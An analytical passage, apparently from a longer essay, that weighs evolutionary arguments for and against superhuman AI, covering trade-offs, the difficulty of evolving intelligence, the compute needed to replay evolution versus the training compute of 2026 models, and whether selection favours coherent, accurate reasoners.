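The theorem rules out any mind, human or machine, that beats all rivals on every conceivable problem. But as one reader replied to Hoel, humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of things. If all functions were equally likely, natural selection would work no better than random search, and a brain would use energy without providing any benefit. Intelligence evolved because the world has regularities, which a machine can use too. The theorem does not establish how much of the possible benefit humans already get.

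### What held brains back

That leaves Hoel's broader principle, which depends on examples from biology. The blogger Kaura (2017) replied to both Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that their trade-offs are real but come mostly from using living cells to think. The three answers to the evolutionary optimality challenge classify these trade-offs fairly well.

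Energy is the clearest example of a changed trade-off. An adult brain uses 400 kilocalories a day, or about 20 watts. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much power the largest AI data centres can supply to their computers. In September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts, enough for about 47 million brains. By November a New Carlisle site shared by Anthropic and Amazon had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, enough for about 52 million brains, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 37 to 73 million brains for New Carlisle.

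We cannot conclude that the site does as much cognitive work as 52 million people. The figure is for power capacity rather than use, a data centre may be running thousands of unrelated jobs, and a chip may do less per watt than a brain. Kaura grants that in 2017 brains still beat supercomputers at many fairly basic tasks, mostly because so many neurons work at once. The comparison is between energy budgets: foragers had to feed any extra brain tissue themselves, whereas a company can sign a contract for another hundred megawatts.

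Neither the width of the pelvis nor slow maturation limits AI. Human parents feed a child for well over a decade while its brain grows and learns, and a child that took even longer to mature would be more likely to die before having children of its own. Training a large AI model also takes a long time, but developers can then copy the finished weights onto as many computers as they can afford, whereas humans cannot pass on a trained brain.

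Other limits on the brain are cases of evolutionary incapacity, because they come from the materials it is made of. Kaura describes the problem of fitting in more neurons. Smaller, closely packed cells seem to process complex information better, since signals have less far to travel. But neurons in the cortex are already near the size at which random openings of their membrane channels would make them fire by mistake. Making the whole brain bigger instead moves its regions further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million. Evolution could adjust the thickness of nerve fibres but could not replace them with optical ones.

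Evolution also may not have had enough time. Selection is slow, so even if some mutations would make people cleverer without major drawbacks, they might well have spread only partway through the population. The fact that evolution "stopped" at us is also weak evidence of a ceiling just above human intelligence. The first species clever enough to ask why nothing cleverer evolved is likely to ask fairly soon after reaching that level, whether or not there is such a ceiling.

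Value discordance applies here because selection rewarded leaving descendants, and discovering things was at best a means to that. Someone in a small band could often do better by being likeable and borrowing other people's good ideas than by having their own. Kaura suggests that some of our reasoning biases helped people get along in groups. Selection also did not favor skill at number theory or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to show how low the human standard can be. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player in history, yet writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult.

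Kaura also points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. If abilities traded off against one another in the way Hoel describes, people with good memories ought to be worse at something else. But this is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it looks. Every household has to choose between spending on its home and spending on its car, yet those with expensive homes also tend to have expensive cars, because some households have more to spend overall. Brains may likewise differ in their overall resources, through health or genetic luck, while each still faces a trade-off in how it uses them.

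The correlation does suggest that most people are not at the limit of what a human brain can do. If they were, they could gain in one ability only by losing in another. As the reader who mentioned lizards pointed out, there may be a boundary beyond which every improvement makes something else worse, and humans could be a long way inside it. Speed also has a limit, the speed of light, yet machines can go much faster than we can run.

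Some trade-offs hold for any thinker, whether brain or computer. For example, sorting a million names by comparing them two at a time can take about 18.5 million comparisons, even with the best method. But because such limits apply equally to every thinker, they do not show that humans are close to the best possible.

### The argument against the AI of late 2026

AI systems in 2017 were specialised, which supported the sceptics' case. Hoel pointed to one AI that flew planes and another that filtered spam, and cited research by Julian Togelius in which no program played well across a whole set of fairly similar computer games. In a later postscript, Hoel accepts that single systems now do very well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects AI as general as a human within his lifetime. He still thinks superintelligence, by which he means something that would make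 humans look like children at best, is impossible.

Goldfeder and colleagues made the newest version of the case for specialists in February 2026. They think humans are not general thinkers, because we are good at what mattered for survival and can't see most of what we are bad at. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of those, so in practice people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They also warn of "negative transfer", where training a network on one task makes it worse at another, and argue that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. But they expect machines to outdo people, and they want developers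 to aim for systems that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any task worth doing. If humans are specialists too, then an argument from trade-offs can support the case for superhuman AI.

Since then, general-purpose models have had remarkable successes in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google that studies the models' mistakes, begins by listing some of these successes. They include computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Bernhard Riemann proposed the original hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it ever since.

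General models have also begun to design proteins, once the favourite example of what specialised models could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that its GPT-6 models do this by reasoning and writing code. The figures given by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) are mixed. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 worked (10.9 per cent), with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built only for designing proteins, reported a success rate of 19 per cent.

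That looks like a win for the specialist, although the two percentages come from separate experiments. In a second round of laboratory tests, the task was to redesign the parts of six small antibodies that bind their targets, and 128 of 182 new versions worked. On MotifBench, a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI's newest internal model scored well above it, with 43.7 per cent of its designs meeting the requirements, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests still have to show whether that advantage is real. Even so, a general system has come close to a specialist at the specialist's own task and may have passed it, which we would not expect from Kevin Kelly's rule about Swiss army knives.

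Yet the best general models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Oran Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 such questions, including one that asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Part of that fall is expected, because four independent answers that are each 97 per cent likely to be right will all be right only 89 per cent of the time. The questions were also developed from ones that at least one model had got wrong, so everyday use would probably produce fewer errors. Nearly three quarters of the mistakes were about what was in a picture, and giving the models longer to think helped much less there than it did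 with text.

Machines have surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics, and they are least reliable at some of the things that evolution made easy for us. Natural selection shaped sight for hundreds of millions of years but never rewarded skill at number theory. If human ability were the limit of what is possible, machines should have found it hard to beat us at anything.

### Which premise fails

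Line 4, the premise that whatever limits evolved minds also limits machines, fails. The known drawbacks of a larger or faster brain come from food, birth, childhood and the properties of cells, and AI systems do not have them. Chess programs had already shown that human performance is not the upper limit for a narrow task. The mathematical results of 2026 show the same for work that people used to regard as the height of human thought, and the systems that produced them can also write software and hold a conversation.

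Line 1 is also doubtful. Selection might easily have failed to produce a better mind that was possible, because that mind used too many calories, needed materials that genes cannot make, or had not had time to spread. But line 4 matters more for predicting AI, because engineers can work with materials other than cells, even if natural selection had already reached the best mind that cells can support.

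None of this proves that a machine will ever be better than people at everything. It only removes an argument against the possibility, and good designs might still be very hard to find. The amount of computation that evolution used has some bearing on how hard. As of December 2026, Kevin Kelly's forecast that no single system would do everything better than we do is still correct. His explanation, that being better at some things requires being worse at others, has held up less well. The weaknesses of current models do not look like a consequence of their skill at mathematics, and the same models are improving both at mathematics and in the areas where they are weak.

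The point about trade-offs is partly right. With a fixed amount of computing power, a system that concentrates on one task can usually do it better than one that has to learn a hundred. Developers therefore build many large models to send each piece of text through only some of their parameters, so that different parts can specialise. But they can also merge separate specialists into one network, as the K2 team did, whereas a squirrel cannot add a chimpanzee's skill with tools to its own memory for acorns. A machine can also switch between ways of working, as Kaura predicted, or write itself a special-purpose program when it needs one. GPT-6 does roughly this when it designs a protein, writing and running code to explore which shapes might fit.

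Kelly's objection to "thinkism", the belief that more intelligence is all it takes to solve a problem, also holds up. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything on the subject and thinking hard, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet, and experiments to collect it can go no faster than the cells do. For example, OpenAI's model could propose protein designs on a computer, but somebody had to make 322 of them in a laboratory to learn which 35 would work. A more intelligent model might need fewer attempts, but the laboratory work would still take time.

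## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about the difficulty of building it

Sceptics about superhuman AI cite the minds that evolution failed to produce, but optimists point out that it did produce human intelligence. Mutation and natural selection turned wormlike animals into humans without any planning. Engineers can plan, so perhaps they can do something similar, and do it faster.

### Two versions of the argument

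The roboticist Hans Moravec was already making this argument in 1976. He compared building intelligence to flight, since birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do so, we can too before long, meaning within centuries. He says one could resist the argument by claiming, for example, that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce. He therefore adds to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who suspects extraordinary luck has to deny the first premise.

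Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the argument into two versions. The argument from problem difficulty goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it was not very hard for evolution.
3. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

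The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps lines 1 and 2 but continues with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out as much selection as our ancestors went through, by breeding programs instead of animals, and that this will produce programs as intelligent as we are.

Line 1 is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant line 4. Line 3 needs more support than it usually gets. Evolution had no foresight, but it had billions of years and, on one very rough estimate, between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms to try things out on. In his talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper bound on the difficulty of a problem. He lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution and fairly easy for modern humans. But these examples only show that engineers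 outperform evolution on some problems, and intelligence might not be one of them.

The evolutionary argument also risks being circular. Someone who is sure that programmers will keep finding clever tricks should expect them to solve even problems that were too hard for evolution, and so doesn't need the argument. It can only change the minds of people with moderate confidence in programmers.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

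Shulman points out that an observation selection effect undermines the usual reason for accepting line 2. We usually assume that whatever evolved here was not absurdly unlikely. If sonar evolved on only one in a trillion planets with life, we would not expect to find bats on ours. This reasoning fails for intelligence because only intelligent creatures can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve, so all of them will find that it evolved on their own planet. They would find this whether it happened on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider.

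Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers that actually exist, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours theories on which there are more observers like you.

Suppose 1,000 planets have life. On the Easy theory, 500 of them produce a civilisation, and on the Hard theory only one does. Each civilisation has the same number of people, and before considering our own existence we think the theories are equally likely.

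- With self-sampling alone, the odds stay at 1:1. On either theory, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding ourselves on one tells us nothing.
- With self-indication added, the odds become 500:1 for Easy, or 99.8 per cent, because Easy has 500 times as many observers.

Sonar is different because intelligent beings could exist without it. If sonar exists on 1 per cent of planets with civilisations under one theory and on 90 per cent under another, discovering that bats have sonar favours the second theory by 90:1, even with self-sampling alone.

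The example assumes that at least one planet produces observers under either theory. If the universe had so few planets that the Hard theory predicted no observers anywhere, our existence would be evidence against that theory, even with self-sampling. The problem arises in a universe large enough for very unlikely events to happen somewhere.

Self-indication would nearly settle the matter in favour of line 2, but the conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumption. Even if biologists found evidence favouring, by a trillion trillion to one, the theory that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence, a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory was false. The same believer must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if they initially gave the idea any nonzero probability. Observations still have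 some influence. Humans appeared late in Earth's history and no aliens have arrived, which suggests that intelligence does not evolve quickly on every planet. For anyone who finds the rule too insensitive to evidence, Shulman and Bostrom recommend looking at the details of evolutionary history instead.

### Octopuses, crows and locks

A selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved at least once among our own ancestors, but not that clever animals evolved on other branches of the family tree. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow called Betty, without any training, bent a straight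 wire into a hook to get a bucket of food. Evolution got from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal several times, so that step can't have been extremely hard.

However, all these animals inherited the same kind of nervous system, which evolved only once and so could have been a fluke. Their common ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved in many lines of animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that could never be scaled up to human intelligence. No other animal has reached the human level, but this may not count against line 2, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have already driven many large animals to extinction.

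The timing of our evolution provides separate evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, which is of the same order as the total time the planet can support life. Carter put that total at about 10 billion years, while more recent estimates put it at about 5.5 billion, with about one billion remaining. Nothing obvious connects the typical time needed for intelligence to evolve with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if they were similar. If the typical time were much shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like ours never produce intelligence. This counts against line 2, though the argument depends on starting with a very wide range of guesses about the typical time.

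The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain how such dates can help us estimate the number of unlikely steps. In his example, people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. One lock might take ten hours on average and another a million years, but in the successful attempts both must have been picked within the hour. We therefore can't work out from the times how hard the hardest locks were, but we can estimate roughly how many hard locks there were, because the hard locks and the time left over at the end tend to divide the hour about equally.

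In the simplest model, if all n hard steps were completed, the probability that they were completed within the first fraction f of the available time is fⁿ. By more recent estimates, humans appeared about four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With one hard step, 80 per cent of civilisations would appear that early. With seven, the share would be 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, and with a hundred, about one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were fewer than eight hard steps. That limit is too precise, because a one-in-five event is not surprising and even fourteen steps would give 4 per cent. But if the model is right, there cannot have been hundreds of hard steps.

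The model also makes it unlikely that many hard steps happened recently. Suppose there were seven and the last was the arrival of human intelligence. The other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8 per cent. Earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, matter less to engineers, who already have computers. A lucky early design for nervous systems could matter most, because a bad design might have filled the same niche and never led to intelligence, and that luck would not show up in the timing evidence.

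Line 2 is therefore plausible for evolution from simple nervous systems to clever animals. Evolution from clever animals to humans could still contain a hard step, since it happened only once.

### The cost of replaying evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on there being enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much it would take to simulate in one year all the brain activity since nervous systems appeared.

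The estimate starts with 10¹⁹ insects, each with 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. 100,000 is high for an insect, since most small ones have only a few thousand. The insects total 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running it a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The computing power required then depends on how detailed each simulated neuron is.

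| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for the replay | Total operations over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly abstract | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic, with many compartments | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one should be 10³⁴. Getting 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, and even the least demanding model they describe needs about one.

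The correction strengthens their conclusion that the replay was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would have taken 100 years to reach 10³¹ and about 120 to reach 10³⁴.

But most of that brain activity had little to do with making anyone more intelligent. Evolution also shaped immune systems and fur, and kept producing mutations that had already proved lethal many times. In dangerous places, where animals die young, learning brought little advantage. An engineer evolving computer programs could avoid much of this waste and test them on tasks far shorter than a lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they found no good way to narrow that down. But if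 intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, reliably reproducing it would mean simulating many planets, so the figures in the table are an upper bound only if line 2 is true.

### What developers needed in practice

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the same idea in a draft report that forecast when AI would transform the economy. Cotra made several estimates of the computation needed to train such a system. The highest, the "evolution anchor", was about 10⁴¹ operations, which is close to the lowest total in the table. This was a reasonable upper limit, because nobody knew then how much less computation would be enough.

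The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. Even if the computation used to train frontier language models kept growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, reaching 10⁴¹ operations would take about another 20 years.

Some leading models used still less. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 report on how the Claude models were improving, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes the low totals to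 rapid progress in algorithms. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform thinks the biggest Claude models probably used more. These would include Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One estimate in an online discussion, *my picture of the present in ai*, is about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos, which would still be a hundred trillion times less than the evolution anchor.

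Developers have built systems that can prove theorems and write software using a tiny fraction of the computation in any version of the replay, so they did not need to match evolution's total. They trained these systems with gradient descent rather than by evolving programs, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms turned out to be unnecessary. The argument from problem difficulty has held up better because line 3 allows engineers to use any method, including gradient descent.

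The comparison is too favourable to the engineers, because a language model starts with trillions of words that come, directly or indirectly, from people, while evolution started without any examples of intelligent behaviour. Those words contain the results of millions of years of brain evolution and thousands of years of culture, including arithmetic, law and the idea of a proof. A student can learn calculus in a year, but that doesn't show how hard it was to invent. The figure of 10²⁶ operations also leaves out failed experiments and the training of earlier models.

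Models do not get all their ability from predicting text. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7), which were almost equally good at prediction after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Kaplan uses the figures to illustrate how much reinforcement learning can add. But the reinforcement learning started with networks that had already learned from human writing, so the figures do not measure what the same amount of reinforcement learning would achieve without that earlier learning.

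A better test of how hard intelligence is to discover would be a system that reached similar abilities without any human data. Current models learn from human data, so their success is weaker evidence about that question and about line 2. Even if intelligence is so rare that it evolved only on Earth in this galaxy, engineers might still be able to build it fairly cheaply because they can use what humans have written.

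## Whether selection favours coherent and accurate reasoners

Many forecasters expect advanced AI to be rational as well as clever. They think it will have accurate beliefs and pursue one stable set of goals, because an agent that works against itself wastes effort. But if rationality is so useful, it is odd that humans evolved to be irrational in so many ways. For example, people buy cigarettes and nicotine patches on the same day, and most drivers think they are better than average.

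### Coherence and the money pump

The usual standard of rational choice is expected-utility maximisation. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an act = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the act × utility of the outcome)

Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so carrying it is the better choice. Someone who wrongly puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent calculates 9 for leaving it, and goes out without it. Choosing well therefore requires accurate probabilities as well as consistent preferences.

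In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences follow a few rules chooses as if maximising expected utility. One rule is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C (transitivity). Another is that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both options does not change which one you prefer (independence).

Coherence arguments try to show that breaking such rules leaves an agent worse off, and the best known is the money pump. Suppose Ann prefers a red mug to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one, and will pay a cent to swap her mug for one she prefers. She starts with the green mug. She pays a trader a cent to swap it for the blue one, another cent to swap the blue one for the red one, and a third to swap the red one for the green one. She now has her original mug and three cents less. A thousand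 rounds would cost her 30 dollars. A cleverer Ann would notice this and change her preferences, so intelligent agents should tend to become coherent.

The money pump argument proves less than that. Ann could keep her preferences and refuse the first trade because she sees where it leads. If nobody ever offers her these trades, her preferences do her no harm, and natural selection would not remove them. The argument also supports only transitivity, and the arguments for independence are more disputed.

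We also don't know what Ann is choosing between. If she enjoys swapping mugs, she has paid three cents for three pleasant swaps. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if we describe the outcomes in enough detail, so we can't predict what a coherent agent will do until we know what it cares about. A coherent agent also need not be ambitious, since someone who only wants a quiet afternoon can follow every rule of coherence.

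### Animals that choose in circles

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can break transitivity even while getting as much food as possible. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that different fruits take different amounts of time to handle, and Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) adds that the options may change in the meantime. Together, these two facts can produce a cycle of preferences, for example in an imagined monkey whose rivals will take any fruit it has not started eating by a certain time.

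| Fruit | Food value | Minutes to eat | Minutes until rivals take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Banana | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cherries | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Given an apple and a banana, the monkey should start with the apple, because the banana will still be there four minutes later. Given a banana and cherries, it should start with the banana and still have time for the cherries. Given an apple and cherries, it can eat only one, so it should take the cherries. It therefore picks apple over banana, banana over cherries, and cherries over apple. The inconsistency disappears if we think of it as choosing meals instead of single fruits, because it always gets the larger total.

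The philosopher Samir Okasha examined such cases in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Jonathan Birch's review, Okasha thinks many supposed examples of evolved irrationality are not irrational once we describe the options properly or count benefits to relatives. He accepts one real exception. When a risk such as a harsh winter strikes every carrier of a gene at once, selection can favour preferences that no utility function fits.

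Okasha does not conclude that evolution reliably produces rational agents. According to Robert Wilson, in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha holds that no general proof shows that selection maximises fitness, so claims that a trait is optimal need evidence. Okasha also thinks an organism resembles an agent only if its traits serve a single purpose. Some flowering plants lack this unity because genes in their mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) stop them from making pollen. Those genes are normally passed on only through seeds, so they lose nothing when the plant has no pollen, but the plant loses one of its two ways to reproduce. Wilson replies that unity of purpose comes in degrees, and that people also have plenty of inner conflict.

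Animals are often consistent about things that matter to them. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies rank different strains of females in a consistent order, and that their choices help them have more offspring. The ranking covered ten strains, according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. If the flies had chosen at random in each of the 45 possible pairs, a perfectly consistent ranking would have come up about once in ten million tries.

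The worms in the latter study also chose food as if maximising utility. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at particular doses of three smells, worms of the same species can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it traces this cycle to single sensory neurons. The cycle looks like a limitation of a very small nervous system, and there is no sign that it helps the worm.

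Humans sometimes do worse than simpler animals. If a reward is randomly placed behind the left door 70 per cent of the time and the right door otherwise, the best strategy is to choose left every time. Many species do this, but people tend to choose left about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right on only 58 per cent of tries (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Feher da Silva and Baldo studied this habit in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (2012) by simulating the evolution of artificial animals that had to predict a repeating sequence. The animals could learn a sequence short enough for their neural capacity. People may likewise be looking for a pattern, which is a good habit unless the sequence is random.

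### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection works against accurate perception. In their view, what we see is like the icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon helps you open a file, but the file is neither blue nor rectangular.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues support this with a model in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which they explain using three foods. An animal can't see which food is which. It receives one of two signals from each item and has to choose between an item that gives signal 1 and one that gives signal 2.

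| Food | Share of all food | Fitness gained | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

By Bayes' rule, an item that gives signal 1 is excellent, fair or poor with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. For signal 2, the probabilities are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. An animal with the "Truth" strategy finds the most likely food quality for each signal and treats it as certain, so it takes signal 1 to mean fair food and signal 2 to mean poor food. It chooses signal 1 and gains (20 + 36 + 9) ÷ 13 = 5 on average. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy weighs every possible quality by its probability. It chooses signal 2 and gains (60 + 12 + 27) ÷ 15 = 6.6 on average, so its descendants take over the population.

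Prakash and colleagues then state a general theorem. With n possible signals, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with probability at least (n − 3) ÷ (n − 1), taken over all possible fitness values and prior probabilities. That is 78 per cent for ten signals and 98 per cent for a hundred. These figures are doubtful because the proof treats the two animals' favourite signals as randomly paired, when both animals use the same fitness values and probabilities and so will often agree. If each signal identified the food almost perfectly, they would nearly always agree, however many signals there were.

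The larger problem is the model's definition of truth. Both animals begin with the same accurate probabilities. The Fitness-only animal uses all of them to maximise expected utility, with fitness as the utility. The Truth animal acts only on the most likely possibility and ignores the rest, like someone who leaves their umbrella at home because it probably won't rain. The example shows that ignoring the other possibilities is a mistake, but accurate beliefs could still be an advantage.

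Hoffman's group also makes a broader argument that does not depend on this contrast. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* proves that nearly all payoff functions fail to preserve structures in the world, such as the order of quantities. Senses tuned to payoffs would then lose those structures too. The proof gives equal weight to every possible payoff function, much as the no-free-lunch theorem does to every problem. The paper defends this weighting as the only unbiased choice, but real payoffs, like real problems, have regularities.

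Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, object that animals have many goals but only one set of senses. They imagine a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water. If the frog only laid eggs, it could manage with senses that registered water as just "good" or "bad" and confused very salty pools with fresh ones. But the frog also eats fly larvae, which do best in fresh water, so confusing the two kinds of pool would make it go hungry. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between senses tuned to usefulness and accurate senses disappeared as the number of independent goals rose.

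Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* gives a mathematical version of this result. When one fixed way of representing the world has to serve many tasks, selection preserves the distinctions those tasks depend on, as far as capacity allows. Prakash and colleagues' result is the special case with a single task. Dalla Riva also cites an earlier objection by Anderson, which applies even if the frog only lays eggs. A frog that senses only that the water is bad cannot tell whether to look for saltier or fresher water.

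Dalla Riva's framework covers any system with a fixed representation and many objectives, and a language model fits that description fairly well. It uses the same weights to translate a letter, correct a program and explain a disease, so training should favour accurate representations of whatever those tasks depend on. Training puts much less pressure on beliefs that never affect the score.

### Self-deception and overconfidence

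False beliefs are sometimes useful. A discussion on Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that perceives a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and so escapes more often. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would do just as well. The error helps only if the animal's rule for when to flee is harder to change than its eyesight.

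The same applies to Dominic Johnson and James Fowler's well-known 2011 model of overconfidence. Two animals can each claim some food. If only one claims it, it gets the food without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one gets the food. Suppose the food is worth 10 units of fitness and each animal loses 2 in a fight. Claiming the food is then worthwhile even against a rival who will fight, as long as the chance of winning is above 20 per cent. An animal that claims food only when it thinks it is stronger will miss many good opportunities, so selection favours animals that overrate themselves. Yet an animal that judged its strength accurately and was willing to claim food at lower odds of winning could do at least as well. Selection also favours the bias only when the food is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

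The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people deceive themselves to deceive others. A liar may look nervous or forget which story to tell, while someone who believes their own boasts has nothing to hide. In this case, a rule for acting more boldly can't replace a false belief, because other people look for signs of what you really think. How much self-deception helps depends on how well people detect conscious lies, and in experiments with strangers they do only slightly better than chance.

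Some delusions may benefit a whole group. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) models selfish agents that can misperceive their payoffs. In less competitive environments, the agents evolve misperceptions that lead them to cooperate. If one of them came to see the real payoffs, it could exploit its neighbours and do better than they did, at least for a while.

### Which departures a machine might share

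Some human and animal lapses come from trade-offs that differ for machines. Accuracy takes effort, and *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) treats an organism's fitness as depending on both its errors and the resources it uses to process information. Animals seem more careful when more is at stake. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys choose between foods more consistently when hungry. A data centre has far more energy than a brain, but its owners still pay for every second of computing, so AI systems will take shortcuts too.

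A shortcut can fail when conditions change. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two options with different chances of a reward. The birds preferred the option with the lower chance if it signalled immediately whether the reward was coming, even though they could not use the information. In the wild, early information is useful, because a predator that knows its prey has escaped can give up the chase. A machine's shortcuts would suit its training tasks and could similarly mislead it elsewhere.

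Evolutionary incapacity explains the worms' circular choices, and perhaps biases that compensate for a rule that selection could not easily change. An engineer can often keep an estimate separate from the decision based on it. For example, an engineer can set a smoke alarm to go off at a 5 per cent chance of fire without making it overestimate that chance. But neural networks reuse the same connections for different tasks, so some could have faults like the worms'.

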